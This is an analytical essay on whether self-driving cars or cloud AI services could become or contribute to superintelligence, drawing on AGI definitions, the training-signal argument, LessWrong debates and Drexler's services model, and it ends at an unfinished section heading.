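# Whether self-driving cars or cloud systems could give rise to superintelligence

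## What the question means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some companies now aim to build one, but in theory, one could also grow out of AI products built for other purposes. Self-driving cars and cloud services are natural test cases because both are in daily use and draw on enormous amounts of data and computing power. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, has claimed that Tesla will make artificial general intelligence, the stage that most writers place just before superintelligence.

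A driving system does one job, while many cloud services now run models that people use for tasks as varied as legal drafting, programming and mathematics. To become superintelligent, a car's software would have to become general and then superhuman in all areas, while some cloud services may need only the second step.

### Narrow, general and superintelligent systems

A narrow system is one that engineers build and train for one kind of task. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates it as more accurate at this than the most capable scientists, but it is no use for unrelated tasks.

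A general-purpose model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks. The definition in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) includes tasks for which nobody specifically trained the model. The models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are examples.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system able to do the full range of cognitive tasks that people do. People disagree about whether it exists yet. The leading candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, under the organisers'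 standard set-up, and 99.9% under one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. However, the organisers warn against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

People mean different things by "AGI". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions, among them OpenAI's, which requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also includes a press report of an agreement under which OpenAI would reach AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, because the set of things one could ask of them was open-ended. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told him that a truly intelligent system should not have to take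 in the whole internet first. The two could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Even a shared definition would leave problems of measurement, since *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests miss part of the breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

Superintelligence has no accepted example. The nearest so far comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four machine checks on the formal version, and all four finished without errors. That is strong evidence of what a person and a general-purpose model can do in one domain, but Bostrom's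 definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set an even higher bar in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It should also be perhaps ten times as fast as those experts. They expressly exclude AlphaFold and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which are each superhuman in a single domain.

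All these definitions depend on two separate measurements, how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general but barely coherent. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Morris built a scale on this distinction, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises it. A "competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scale applies these grades to both narrow and general systems, so AlphaGo counts as a narrow virtuoso. General systems from around 2024 were graded "emerging", the lowest level, but that rating predates the current models.

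Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that breadth comes in degrees too, and they propose five levels of it, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also sets out. Their graded version is more useful for a driving system because it lets us ask whether a car's model has become somewhat less narrow, long before anyone could call it general.

### How a driving system works

A self-driving car carries cameras, usually radar, and in many designs lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Many times a second, the car's computer feeds the readings into a model. In older designs, separate pieces of software locate the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, estimate where each will be a few seconds later, and pick a path among them. In newer designs, a single large neural network does most of the processing from camera image to path. Both kinds output only a path and a speed. A controller converts these into a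 steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake, the car moves, and the cycle repeats with new readings.

Engineers train a self-driving car's neural network in a data centre, not in the car. A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets them. Engineers run the model on recorded or simulated drives, compare its output with what a good driver did (or score it for safety and smoothness), and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times and then copy the finished weights into every car. Running the finished model is called inference, and in the usual design it doesn't change the weights.

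A car that has driven for a year on the same software drives no better than it did at the start, but its recordings may still be useful. In fleet learning, the company collects data from many vehicles, trains one model centrally and sends it to all of them. If anything in this system were to grow more intelligent, it would be the model in the data centre, which changes only when the company trains it again.

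SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the six levels that engineers use to describe how far a car drives itself. At Levels 0 to 2 the human driver remains in charge. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary interventions such as automatic emergency braking, Level 1 covers sustained help with either steering or speed, and Level 2 covers sustained help with both. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged. A Level 3 system needs a person ready to take over. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without one, but it drives only under set conditions, such as within one mapped city. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could. No Level 5 car exists yet. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann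 LeCun pointed this out to Musk in November 2026, after Musk had announced the arrival of superintelligence.

The levels of driving automation describe who does the driving and under what conditions, not progress towards general intelligence. A Level 5 car that could drive on any road in any weather, but do nothing else, would still be a narrow system. Whether engineers could build such a car without giving it a much wider understanding of the world is a separate, open question.

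### Two things called cloud systems

A cloud system is software that runs in data centres and that people use over a network. The phrase covers two very different things.

"Cloud system" can mean the narrow software that runs a data centre. This software assigns jobs to machines, predicts which disks will fail, or adjusts the cooling. It takes in data such as temperatures and queue lengths, and it outputs settings. Its prospects of becoming superintelligent are much like a driving system's, because it has one task and no obvious way to expand beyond it.

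The other is the general-purpose model that a company sells as a service. A customer sends a request, and the company's machines run inference on it and return an answer. Copies of the same weights serve all the customers at once. Genewein and colleagues describe today's models as "frozen-parameter" models, meaning that the weights stay fixed after training, as they do in the car. But a language model's performance can change more than a driving model's while its weights stay fixed. Its operator can make it more capable by letting it reason for longer, connecting it to a store of documents, or giving it software tools and letting it take a series of actions towards a goal, which makes it an agent.

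For models sold in this way, developers have largely taken the step from narrow to general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* traces the movement from Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to flexible systems with increasingly broad abilities. Whether a general system can become a superintelligent one remains an open question. Framing the question this way slightly overstates the progress so far, because a general-purpose model is not necessarily an AGI. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that current training methods are insufficient for human-level AGI, though Huang and Brockman evidently disagree. The missing ingredients that Genewein and colleagues name include continual learning, the ability to go on learning after release.

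The two kinds of cloud system need separate evidence. We can't conclude from a cooling controller's large electricity savings that data centres are becoming more intelligent, or learn anything about the controller from a language model's ability to prove theorems.

### Three senses of "give rise to"

Saying that a product could give rise to superintelligence may mean that the product itself becomes superintelligent, that it becomes part of something larger that is superintelligent, or only that it provides resources for building one. A claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another. For example, if a carmaker spent its profits on a separate laboratory that built a superintelligence, the cars would have contributed money but would still be as narrow as before.

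Contribution is the easiest of the three to establish, but without some limit it becomes trivial, since even the power stations that supply a laboratory contribute. One reasonable limit is to count a product only if it made a difference. If the laboratory would have got the same money or data elsewhere at about the same time, the cars explain little about how superintelligence arose.

"Becomes" is also ambiguous, because it could apply to a single model or to a product line. The model that customers use today has fixed weights, so using it will not turn it into a superintelligence, though longer reasoning and better tools can extend what it does. The product line changes over the years as the company replaces one set of weights with another under the same name. If a model helps to train a superintelligent successor, one could say either that the product has become superintelligent or that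 it has contributed to something new. Either reading works if used consistently. Applying the word to the product line seems more natural, because it matches how people ordinarily talk about Claude or a car's driving software.

### Five routes

Self-driving cars or cloud systems might give rise to superintelligence by five routes. Generalisation would make the product itself superintelligent. Combination or spontaneous emergence would make it part of a superintelligence, and research automation or resource supply would make it a contributor to one.

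| Route | For a car | For a cloud system | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation: one system becomes general, then superintelligent | A driving model becomes able to do cognitive work unrelated to driving | A data-centre controller learns unrelated tasks, or a general-purpose model overtakes people in nearly every domain | Training on one task raises ability at distant tasks; one model beats experts almost everywhere | Gains stop near the tasks in the training data |
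| Combination: many systems together are general | The driving model serves as one component of a larger designed system | Many agents or services divide up work that none could do alone | A group solves problems that no member can solve, even with equal computing power | A single good model with the same computing power does as well |
| Spontaneous emergence: a network becomes intelligent though nobody designed it to | Cars that exchange data begin to solve problems together that no engineer set them | Connected services do the same | Broad problem-solving ability in the network that its design does not explain | Ordinary rules, faults and feedback account for whatever the network does |
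| Research automation: the product helps to build better AI | Driving software does useful AI research | A model writes code and runs experiments for its successor | AI progress measurably speeds up because of the product's work | People remain the bottleneck and progress keeps its old pace |
| Resource supply: the product provides data, computing power or money | Video, chips or profits from the fleet go into a general model | Data centres and subscriptions pay for larger training runs | Records of such transfers, and a better model as a result | The resources prove useless, or were easy to get elsewhere |

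The table overlaps with the four pathways from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. Their first pathway, training larger models on more data with more computing power, comes closest to generalisation, and resource supply contributes to it. Their pathway through groups of agents includes both deliberate orchestration and self-organisation, which the table separates because the evidence for each would look so different. Engineers can test a designed team of agents in an afternoon, but self-organisation is harder to identify, and Genewein and colleagues concede that emergence in such systems is poorly understood. They cite Eric Drexler's model of AI services, in which many bounded systems each handle their own task, as one setting where market forces might produce a capable collective. Their recursive improvement pathway is research automation taken to the point where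 each improvement helps produce the next. The remaining pathway, a shift to a new kind of algorithm, has no row in the table and might draw very little on any existing product.

All four of those pathways start from AGI. A general-purpose model is close to AGI or, if Brockman is right, has already reached it. A driving model or a cooling controller would first have to become AGI, and none of the four pathways covers how that would happen.

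The two test cases differ most in their capacity to automate research. The idea of research automation goes back to the statistician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself would produce a series of ever better successors. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* pairs his idea with a more modest description by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote in October 2025 of "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". A language model can take part in such work because it can write programs and plan experiments. A driving model outputs a path and a speed, so it could not do research unless it first became general.

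Several of the routes could operate at once. A car company might sell driving data to a laboratory whose model then speeds up research, and it would be hard afterwards to say which route had mattered most. For a car by itself, generalisation matters most, because it is the only one of the five routes by which the driving system would itself become a superintelligence. It is also fairly easy to test in principle, by taking a model that has learned to drive and giving it a task other than driving.

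## Arguments about one narrow system becoming general

No driving model has yet become a general one, so the case that one could rests on argument. The usual argument starts from how much a driver has to understand. Some people call driving "AGI-complete", usually meaning only that driving everywhere takes general intelligence. The phrase comes from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if a program that solved it could, after some translation, solve all the others in the class too. If driving were AGI-complete in that strict sense, anyone with a perfect driving system could convert it into a system that does legal work or mathematics.

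The argument has three premises:

1. To drive everywhere that a person can, a system must understand people and rare events.
2. Training rewards whatever improves driving, so enough training will produce that understanding.
3. An understanding of people and rare events that is good enough for driving everywhere is a general understanding.

If all three are true, enough training on driving would make a narrow system general. Superintelligence would still be a further step.

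One can make the same argument about the software that runs a data centre. Demand for computing rises with elections, football finals and product launches, so forecasting tomorrow's load perfectly would require understanding human affairs. The same reasoning sounds much less convincing here than it does for cars.

### What driving everywhere requires

*Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, makes a good case for the premise about people and rare events. It accepts that existing systems can plan a route, follow a lane and avoid obstacles, and that cars such as Waymo's can operate in constrained urban areas. Driving becomes harder when other people are hostile. They might box the car in and force it off the road, throw paint at its cameras, or pose as road workers to steal its cargo. The road may also have a sinkhole or debris from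 a landslide. A car that followed every rule perfectly would do far worse than a person at avoiding delay and damage in such situations. The post leaves open whether handling these situations requires AGI.

Many unusual road situations probably don't require general intelligence, because the car outputs only a path and a speed. A sinkhole, a landslide and a sofa that has fallen off a lorry have different causes, but the car can treat them all as surfaces it shouldn't drive over. If someone throws paint on a camera, the car should stop safely, regardless of who threw it or why. Someone posing as a road worker is a harder case, since the right response depends on who he is and what he wants. A human driver might notice that he has no van or cones. But a car that stopped, kept its doors locked and called a control room would avoid most of the harm without working out his motives.

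People have overestimated what a task requires before. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Eighteen years later, Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through huge numbers of positions, and it was no use for anything else. People use general intelligence to play chess and to drive, but engineers may find another way to do either task.

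Another objection is that no company has to solve the whole problem. A Level 4 service can choose its city, stay off the roads in a snowstorm and hand awkward situations to a person in an office. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a day and its cars meet something they can't handle once every 10,000 miles. That makes 100 calls for help a day. If each call takes five minutes, the fleet needs a little over eight hours of human attention a day, roughly one person's shift. These numbers are invented, but they show how little human help a company might need to make up for its cars' lack of general intelligence.

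Judging safety by averages also reduces the pressure to make a driving system general. If human drivers have 100 crashes, 99 in ordinary traffic and one in a bizarre situation of the kind the post describes, a system that halves the ordinary crashes and triples the bizarre ones would have about 52. It would be much safer than people overall but worse in the situations that were supposed to require general intelligence. The post ends with the question of whether that trade would be worthwhile, and for a company, an insurer or a regulator it could well be.

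Some commercial pressure towards Level 5 would remain, because private buyers want a car that can go anywhere and a company that runs millions of cars will want fewer calls to its control room. Each call also leaves a recording of a difficult event, which engineers can use for training. Premise 1 may therefore be true of a real Level 5 car. But a company can succeed commercially without building one, and each improvement towards it is likely to cost more and earn less than the last.

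### What the training signal can reach

Premise 2 is partly true. Training rewards any improvement in the model's score, whether it comes from smoother braking or a better grasp of human motives. But a skill that never affects the score gets no training signal, so training has no direct way to build or preserve it.

If a driver needs to spot a fake road worker once in 10 million miles, a billion miles of recordings will contain about 100 examples of that skill, but none of proving a theorem. Collecting ten times as much data would raise the first count to about 1,000 and leave the second at zero.

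The total signal for a skill is roughly *N* × *p* × *d*, where *N* is the number of miles, *p* is the chance that any one mile calls for the skill, and *d* is how much the skill then improves the score. Engineers can compensate for a small *p* by replaying the 100 recordings many times, giving them extra weight, or simulating thousands of variations on them. They can't do the same for theorem proving, because they have no examples to start from. They could add theorems to the training data, but then any mathematical ability would come from the theorems and not from the driving.

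Optimisation tends to narrow a system's abilities. The computer in a car has limited space and power and must respond in a fraction of a second, so a model that runs on it has little capacity to spare. Training directs that capacity towards whatever improves the score. If engineers take a model that knows French poetry and train it only on driving, the new score doesn't reward it for retaining the poetry. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* groups self-driving software with Deep Blue as narrow AI. It attributes the narrowness of chess programs to their design, since they lack both the data and the architecture to succeed in other domains.

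A defender of the argument can partly answer these objections by pointing out that a narrow score can reward fairly broad understanding, because the same understanding can serve many skills. If rare events on the road come in 100,000 kinds and each kind appears three times in the data, a model would learn little by memorising three examples of each. It would do better to learn how objects fall and what people are trying to do, because all 300,000 examples would contribute to that.

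Driving well depends on knowing how things move and what people nearby will do in the next few seconds. A self-driving system could become skilled at contracts or theorems only as a by-product of learning this, and there seems to be less reason to expect such by-products for skills further removed from driving. Experiments on transfer can measure how far its abilities extend beyond driving.

The size of *d* also matters. In the data-centre forecast, yesterday's load and a calendar would probably give a scheduler most of the accuracy it could ever have, so understanding elections would improve its score only slightly. A system in training usually learns the easy patterns first, which leaves less to gain from learning anything deeper. So even if perfect performance would require general understanding, training for better performance won't necessarily produce it.

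### The LessWrong exchange on driverless cars

In 2012, LessWrong users debated whether a driverless car could be the start of an AGI. They were commenting on *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a post prompted by a $15 million investment in the AI start-up Vicarious. One commenter thought a working AGI was more likely to come from expanding a working driverless car than from an academic programme. In a later reply, a user attributed this view to someone called billswift and added that most of the forum would not share it. Several others disputed it, and one pointed out that the driverless car had itself come out of an academic programme.

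Part of the debate concerned premise 3, the step from understanding traffic to understanding in general. One commenter thought that a system needs only limited knowledge of the world to solve a very specific problem. Another replied that every narrow problem is part of a complex real world, and that somebody would eventually notice that a car could serve its passengers better if it understood their wider concerns, and act on it. The counterargument was that a car might well try to predict where its users were going to be, but would do so by tracking their habits or smartphones, without needing to work out their economic and psychological reasons for travelling.

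This answer seems right about training, which favours easy shortcuts such as tracking a phone. A company could still deliberately widen what its cars can do. Driving would then be the reason for building a broader system, but it would contribute little to that system's ability. The breadth would come from the company's decision and whatever new data it brought in.

The converse claim, that an AGI ought to be able to drive, is plausible, and it makes driving a possible measure of progress. But it doesn't support premise 3, because a system that can drive need not be an AGI or become one, even if every AGI could drive.

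In the rest of the exchange, a critic of billswift's position argued that narrow AI doesn't lend itself to gradual improvement, because its designers eventually run into crucial mathematical problems they can't solve. A defender proposed adding a parallel module to solve each new problem and a supervisory module to arbitrate between the old and new modules. In support, the defender cited *The Society of Mind*, a 1986 book by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that describes the mind as a large number of simple agents.

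The page *Learning a Hierarchy* in that book describes how a brain could keep working while it grew in this way. The brain leaves an old system unchanged and builds a new one as a detour around it. The new system takes control only after it has proved able to perform the old one's vital functions, and the brain can then remove some of the old connections. As low-level agents accumulate, so do the layers that manage them, forming a hierarchy with many levels.

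The supervisor is harder to build than this makes it sound. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents made of modules that each handle part of a problem and score the possible next actions. An arbitrator then chooses an action, often by adding the scores together, but they point out that this works less well when the modules' scales aren't comparable. Suppose a driving module rates a left turn at 900 because it measures clearance from danger in metres, while a delivery module rates a right turn at 4 because it measures in dollars. The left turn wins only because of the units. Engineers can fix this by hand for two modules. But when separate teams wrote the modules for separate purposes, someone has to decide how much each goal matters relative to the others, and doing that sensibly in an unfamiliar situation is a large part of what general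 intelligence is for.

The critic's own reply pointed to a different weakness. A machine could have separate modules for driving, walking, stacking small objects and playing the guitar, but it would need another module to talk to people, and having a self-driving car would not make that module any easier to write. The critic calls for a "Turing-complete" conversation module, which presumably means one that could converse competently with a person.

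Conversation modules now exist, so an engineer could connect a general-purpose model to a car and get a machine that both drives and discusses philosophy. This removes the practical obstacle the critic raised but strengthens the underlying point, because developers built those models from text, without help from driving software. If the combined machine is general, its generality comes from the general-purpose model. Such a machine belongs to the combination route. Drexler's services model goes further along that route by doing without a single general system.

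The defender of modules also appealed to evolution, describing the human brain as a "self-swimming fish brain with lots of modules haphazardly attached". Elsewhere in the thread, someone made a similar point about spiders, which are quite narrow, and rats, which are less so. Someone replied that evolution and human engineers work differently, and that evolution took three million years. Fish appeared some 500 million years ago, so the analogy is, if anything, weaker than that figure suggests. In another reply, a commenter conceded that you could make a Legoland by stacking bricks, but doubted that you could derive one by generalising a single blue brick.

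Researchers disagree about whether the brain is a stack of modules. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two families of theory. According to the evolved modularity view, most of our mental machinery is innate and specialised, and general learning exists only in certain modules, if at all. According to the universal learner view, the brain runs something closer to one learning algorithm, which acquires its various skills from experience. If the second view is right, adding modules to a driving system does not repeat what made people intelligent.

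Modern driving systems use a general learning method, but a general method can produce a narrow model, so the universal learner view supports the case for the car less than it may seem to. Engineers can use almost the same training procedure for a network that drives and a network that translates Finnish, and neither network will be able to do the other's job. Some commenters in the thread made a related point about general methods, and one mentioned a recent paper in which the same new strategy had worked well on both images and sentences. A better learning method invented for cars could help someone build an AGI, but the car itself would not have become general. A commenter came close to this point, writing that narrow systems were unlikely to generalise into AGI but contained parts that could be used to build one.

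Evolution also poses a more serious challenge to the argument from the training signal. *General intelligence* notes that humans evolved from earlier hominids through blind natural selection, yet have achieved a wide variety of things in areas for which we have no instincts. Our ancestors never had to prove theorems to survive, so by the reasoning about zero examples we shouldn't be able to prove them, yet some of us can. Theorem proving must have come as a by-product of abilities that natural selection did reward.

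Human evolution shows that large by-products are possible, but it is weaker evidence that they are likely, because natural selection worked on millions of species and only one of them does mathematics. Our ancestors also had to make tools, find food, raise children, keep allies and talk, so their reproductive success depended on a much wider range of abilities than safe and smooth driving does.

### The first-step fallacy

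The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, thought that arguments of this kind mistakenly treat an early success as the first step on a path to full intelligence, when nobody has shown that such a path exists. In "A History of First Step Fallacies" (2012), he credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying this fallacy in the 1960s. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

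In "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists four fallacies about AI. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, and she cites Dreyfus in arguing against it. She argues that common sense is the obstacle researchers keep meeting along this supposed continuum. The second fallacy is the assumption that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. Driving looked like a simpler problem than it was because most adults can do it.

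These two fallacies affect the argument in opposite ways. If driving is much harder than it looks, because it relies on common sense that people use without noticing, then premise 1 is more plausible. But if narrow and general intelligence aren't on a continuum, a car that drives a little better each year might only be improving at the driving that doesn't require common sense, without getting any closer to having it.

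The charge of fallacy shows only that a system's improvement isn't enough to conclude that it is on its way to general intelligence. The system could still be on its way, since some first steps do lead to the larger goal. Anyone applying the charge to self-driving cars therefore also needs a reason to think that progress in driving doesn't lead to general intelligence. The training-signal argument is the best candidate for that reason.

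### The reply from language models

Language models are the obvious counterexample. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next piece of text in millions of web pages, a very narrow stated objective. Given an article followed by "TL;DR", an internet abbreviation that introduces a summary, GPT-2 would write a rough summary, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to summarise. Its successors could translate, do arithmetic and write programs. A sceptic who called next-word prediction an example of the first-step fallacy in 2019 would have badly underestimated how broad these models would become.

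It is fairly clear in outline why training models to predict the next word gave them general abilities. It helps to know some geography to predict the word after "The capital of Peru is", to be able to do physics to predict the last line of a worked physics problem, and to know what a program is for to predict its next line. The objective stays the same, but the knowledge that improves the score varies with the text. Theorem proving, for example, appears often in text but never in driving data, even over a billion miles.

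Text is also an unusually flexible way to ask questions. People can write almost any cognitive task they can describe as the start of a document whose continuation is the answer. Predicting good answers perfectly would therefore be close to AGI-complete in the strict sense, because users could translate other problems into that one. A driving model that outputs a path and a speed gives users no way to ask for legal advice and has no way to provide it.

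The reply therefore refutes the claim that a narrow objective must produce a narrow system, but it isn't enough to support the argument about cars. Many other systems with narrow objectives, including chess programs, Go programs, spam filters and protein-folding models, stayed narrow when they became very good. Text prediction is an exception, and anyone who expects driving to be another would have to show that it resembles text prediction more than it resembles chess.

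Predicting text may not account for all of the breadth of today's models. Developers later trained them to follow instructions and rewarded them for correct answers in mathematics and programming, and this additional training deliberately covered many kinds of task. Still, text prediction gave developers a broad base to work on, and GPT-2's clumsy summaries suggest that some breadth was there from early on.

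### Breadth of data or difficulty of task

The argument from task demands is, in effect, that driving everywhere is so hard that only a general mind could do it. But if difficulty produced generality, the systems built for Go and protein folding should have become general, since researchers struggled with both problems for decades. The success of language models suggests that generality comes from varied training data instead.

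How general a narrow system becomes seems to depend on how wide a range of knowledge it needs to score well, not just on how varied its training data is. If engineers trained a program to sort web pages by language, they could use the entire web, including every mathematics textbook and court judgment, and the program would still learn almost nothing about mathematics or law. It can tell Finnish from French by their common letter combinations, so it doesn't need to understand a page's subject to score well.

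| System | Difficulty of the task | Variety of the data | What improves the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | Very high | Low | Better judgement of Go positions | Narrow |
| Language sorter | Low | Very high | Recognising letter patterns and common words | Narrow |
| Text predictor | From trivial to unsolved | Very high | Knowledge of nearly anything people write about | Broad |
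| Driving model | High | Moderate | Knowledge that changes the best path or speed | Narrow so far |

A car's cameras record more of the world than a Go program's data does, including shop signs, dogs, arguments on the pavement and the weather. But a model trained only to choose a path and a speed can ignore most of this, just as the language sorter can ignore the mathematics. A large fleet is therefore less of an advantage for generality than it sounds, because another billion miles of motorway adds a lot of data but very few new kinds of knowledge that would improve the model's score.

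The comparison can't settle the matter, because the systems in the table differ in other ways. Developers have trained text predictors with vast amounts of computing power and run them in data centres, whereas a driving model has to run on a computer that fits in a car. Driving models may have stayed narrow because they are too small. A fair test would be to train models of the same size, one on driving and one on text, and compare them on tasks that neither had practised. If the argument from the training signal is right, the text model should do much better, but this is only a prediction.

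A carmaker could also train a model to predict the next few seconds of video in full, rather than only the best path. The model's score would then depend on how well it predicted everything in view, including dogs, rain and people arguing. Such a model might acquire a much broader understanding of the physical world, though its training data would still contain very little law or mathematics. Engineers could go further by starting with a general-purpose model already trained on text and teaching it to drive. If the resulting car could discuss a contract with its passenger, that ability would most likely come from the text rather than the driving.

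## Arguments about many services or a network becoming superintelligent

A driving system that never becomes general could still be part of something that does. Several writers expect AI to become general through many limited systems that divide up the work, much as a hospital can treat almost any illness although no single member of its staff can. Some think engineers will assemble such a collection on purpose. Others think it could form through trade between agents with different owners, and a few have suggested that a large enough network might become intelligent without anyone intending it.

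### Drexler's services model

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest account of how a collection of limited systems could become superintelligent. Drexler calls this model Comprehensive AI Services and argues for it over the common picture of superintelligence as a single agent that rewrites its own code.

The basic unit is the AI service, which delivers bounded results for a task with bounded resources in bounded time. In translation, one of Drexler's main examples, the service takes in text, returns the translated text, and is then finished. A very good translator might need to know a lot of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use this knowledge only to translate. Google had already trained one network to translate between 12 pairs of languages with no more weights than it had used for a single pair. The network encoded sentences with the same meaning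 in similar ways, whatever the language.

Services can also use other services. Inside a self-driving car, for instance, perception and planning serve the rest of the system.

The collection is general because developing a new service is itself a bounded task that software can offer as a service. Suppose an olive grower wants a system that sorts olives by ripeness, and none exists. One service works out what she wants and asks her about anything unclear. Another proposes designs, and others train a model on photographs, test it and monitor it for mistakes after she starts using it. The collection can now sort olives. Drexler treats this open-ended ability to develop new capabilities as general intelligence, which he describes as a pool of functions rather than a thing or an agent.

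If a collection of AI services can gradually automate every human task, it can also automate AI research. Designing training methods, writing benchmarks and laying out chips are separate jobs, and none of them needs a system that can do everything. Better tools for these jobs would help make still better tools. This is the feedback loop in Good's argument, but it would run across a whole industry of tools rather than within a single program that rewrites itself. In 2019, Drexler pointed to automated searches for network designs and training settings. People still had to decide what to search through, and he expected that to continue for some time.

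At the end of this process, the services could between them do nearly any task better than people, with no general agent in charge.

Much depends on the assumption that AI can automate every human task. Drexler openly states this as a hypothesis, but anyone who accepts it has already accepted most of what a sceptic would dispute. His model therefore mainly describes what form superintelligence would take, and gives only a weak reason to expect it. One strong point in its favour is that the AI industry already works this way, with people doing the jobs. No single engineer at a large AI company could design the chips, write the training code and interview the olive growers, yet the company keeps producing new services. Drexler's collection of services is roughly that company after software has gradually replaced all the staff.

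The resulting collection of services would be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, which is based on performance, if one is willing to call a collection an intellect. Drexler objects that such definitions confuse competence with the ability to learn. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, but an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. Engineers routinely separate learning from competence when they train a model and then freeze its weights.

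A car's driving software would be one service among thousands in such a collection, used for transport. Cloud companies have a larger part in it because they already sell AI services and the tools for making more, and because people can measure any automation of the companies' own research.

### One system or many

Drexler wrote that a general system might offer both "witty conversation and skillful driving". But he found it implausible that the best way to develop these abilities was to train a single system by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results. He asked what the inputs, outputs and objective of such training would be, and noted that researchers had trouble transferring what a system had learned even between fairly similar games. He preferred separate components for vehicle dynamics and for predicting how people behave near roads, with linked but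 distinct resources for talking to passengers about travel or philosophy.

He also used separate components to address the problem of rare events. Children seldom chase balls across roads but often chase them in playgrounds, so a component that had learned about children in general could help the driving component with a situation it had rarely encountered. Even if driving everywhere requires a broad understanding of people, as in the argument about AGI-complete driving, the driving model itself wouldn't have to acquire it.

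Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report in 2019, drew the opposite lesson from the history of deep learning. In image recognition and language processing, single networks trained from raw input to final output had overtaken systems that engineers had assembled from parts, and he thought the same was happening in robotics. He expected services to come first because they need less computing power. But he argued that, for any given task, an integrated system does better once the data, computing power and model size are large enough. At any moment, assembled systems would do the hardest feasible tasks, and integrated systems would take over those tasks as resources grew.

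Drexler replied that integration must work by some mechanism, and that whatever lets one network combine its abilities should also let engineers connect separate services. For example, services could exchange the numerical codes that networks use internally, and engineers could jointly train two services that are often used together. He also thought that most abilities do little to improve one another. Organic chemistry, ancient Greek and traffic planning barely overlap, so a network would gain little from learning all three.

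Shah suspected that the lack of overlap between subjects has more to do with the limits of human minds than with the subjects themselves. He added that the more tightly engineers integrate services, the harder it is to tell what any one of them is doing. One could test the point about overlap by training two networks on unrelated tasks, connecting their inner layers, and checking whether the networks use the connections after further training.

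Language models have since settled part of this disagreement, mostly in Shah's favour, because one model can do many unrelated jobs. When Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, he acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services. He thought language models had considerably, though not fatally, weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. Otherwise he thought his model had held up well. Companies still adapted general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, and generality had made specialisation easier. He also now thought that people would probably build general agents, even if services made them less valuable.

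This defence concedes a lot about where generality comes from. In the 2019 version, it came from combining specialised parts, whereas in the 2023 version it comes from training on broad data, and the specialised services are ways of using it. Both versions fit Drexler's definition of a service, which limits how long a task runs and what resources it uses, but not how much the system knows. A single answer from Claude is a bounded result of a bounded computation, so it counts as a service even though the model behind it is about as general as AI has become. Drexler can still maintain that nobody needs a general agent, meaning one with open-ended goals, but the claim that nobody needs a general system is much harder to defend.

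Engineers have also built single models that both converse and drive. These models learned to converse mainly from text rather than by reinforcement learning, so they don't strictly refute his remark about witty conversation.

### The pull towards a central agent

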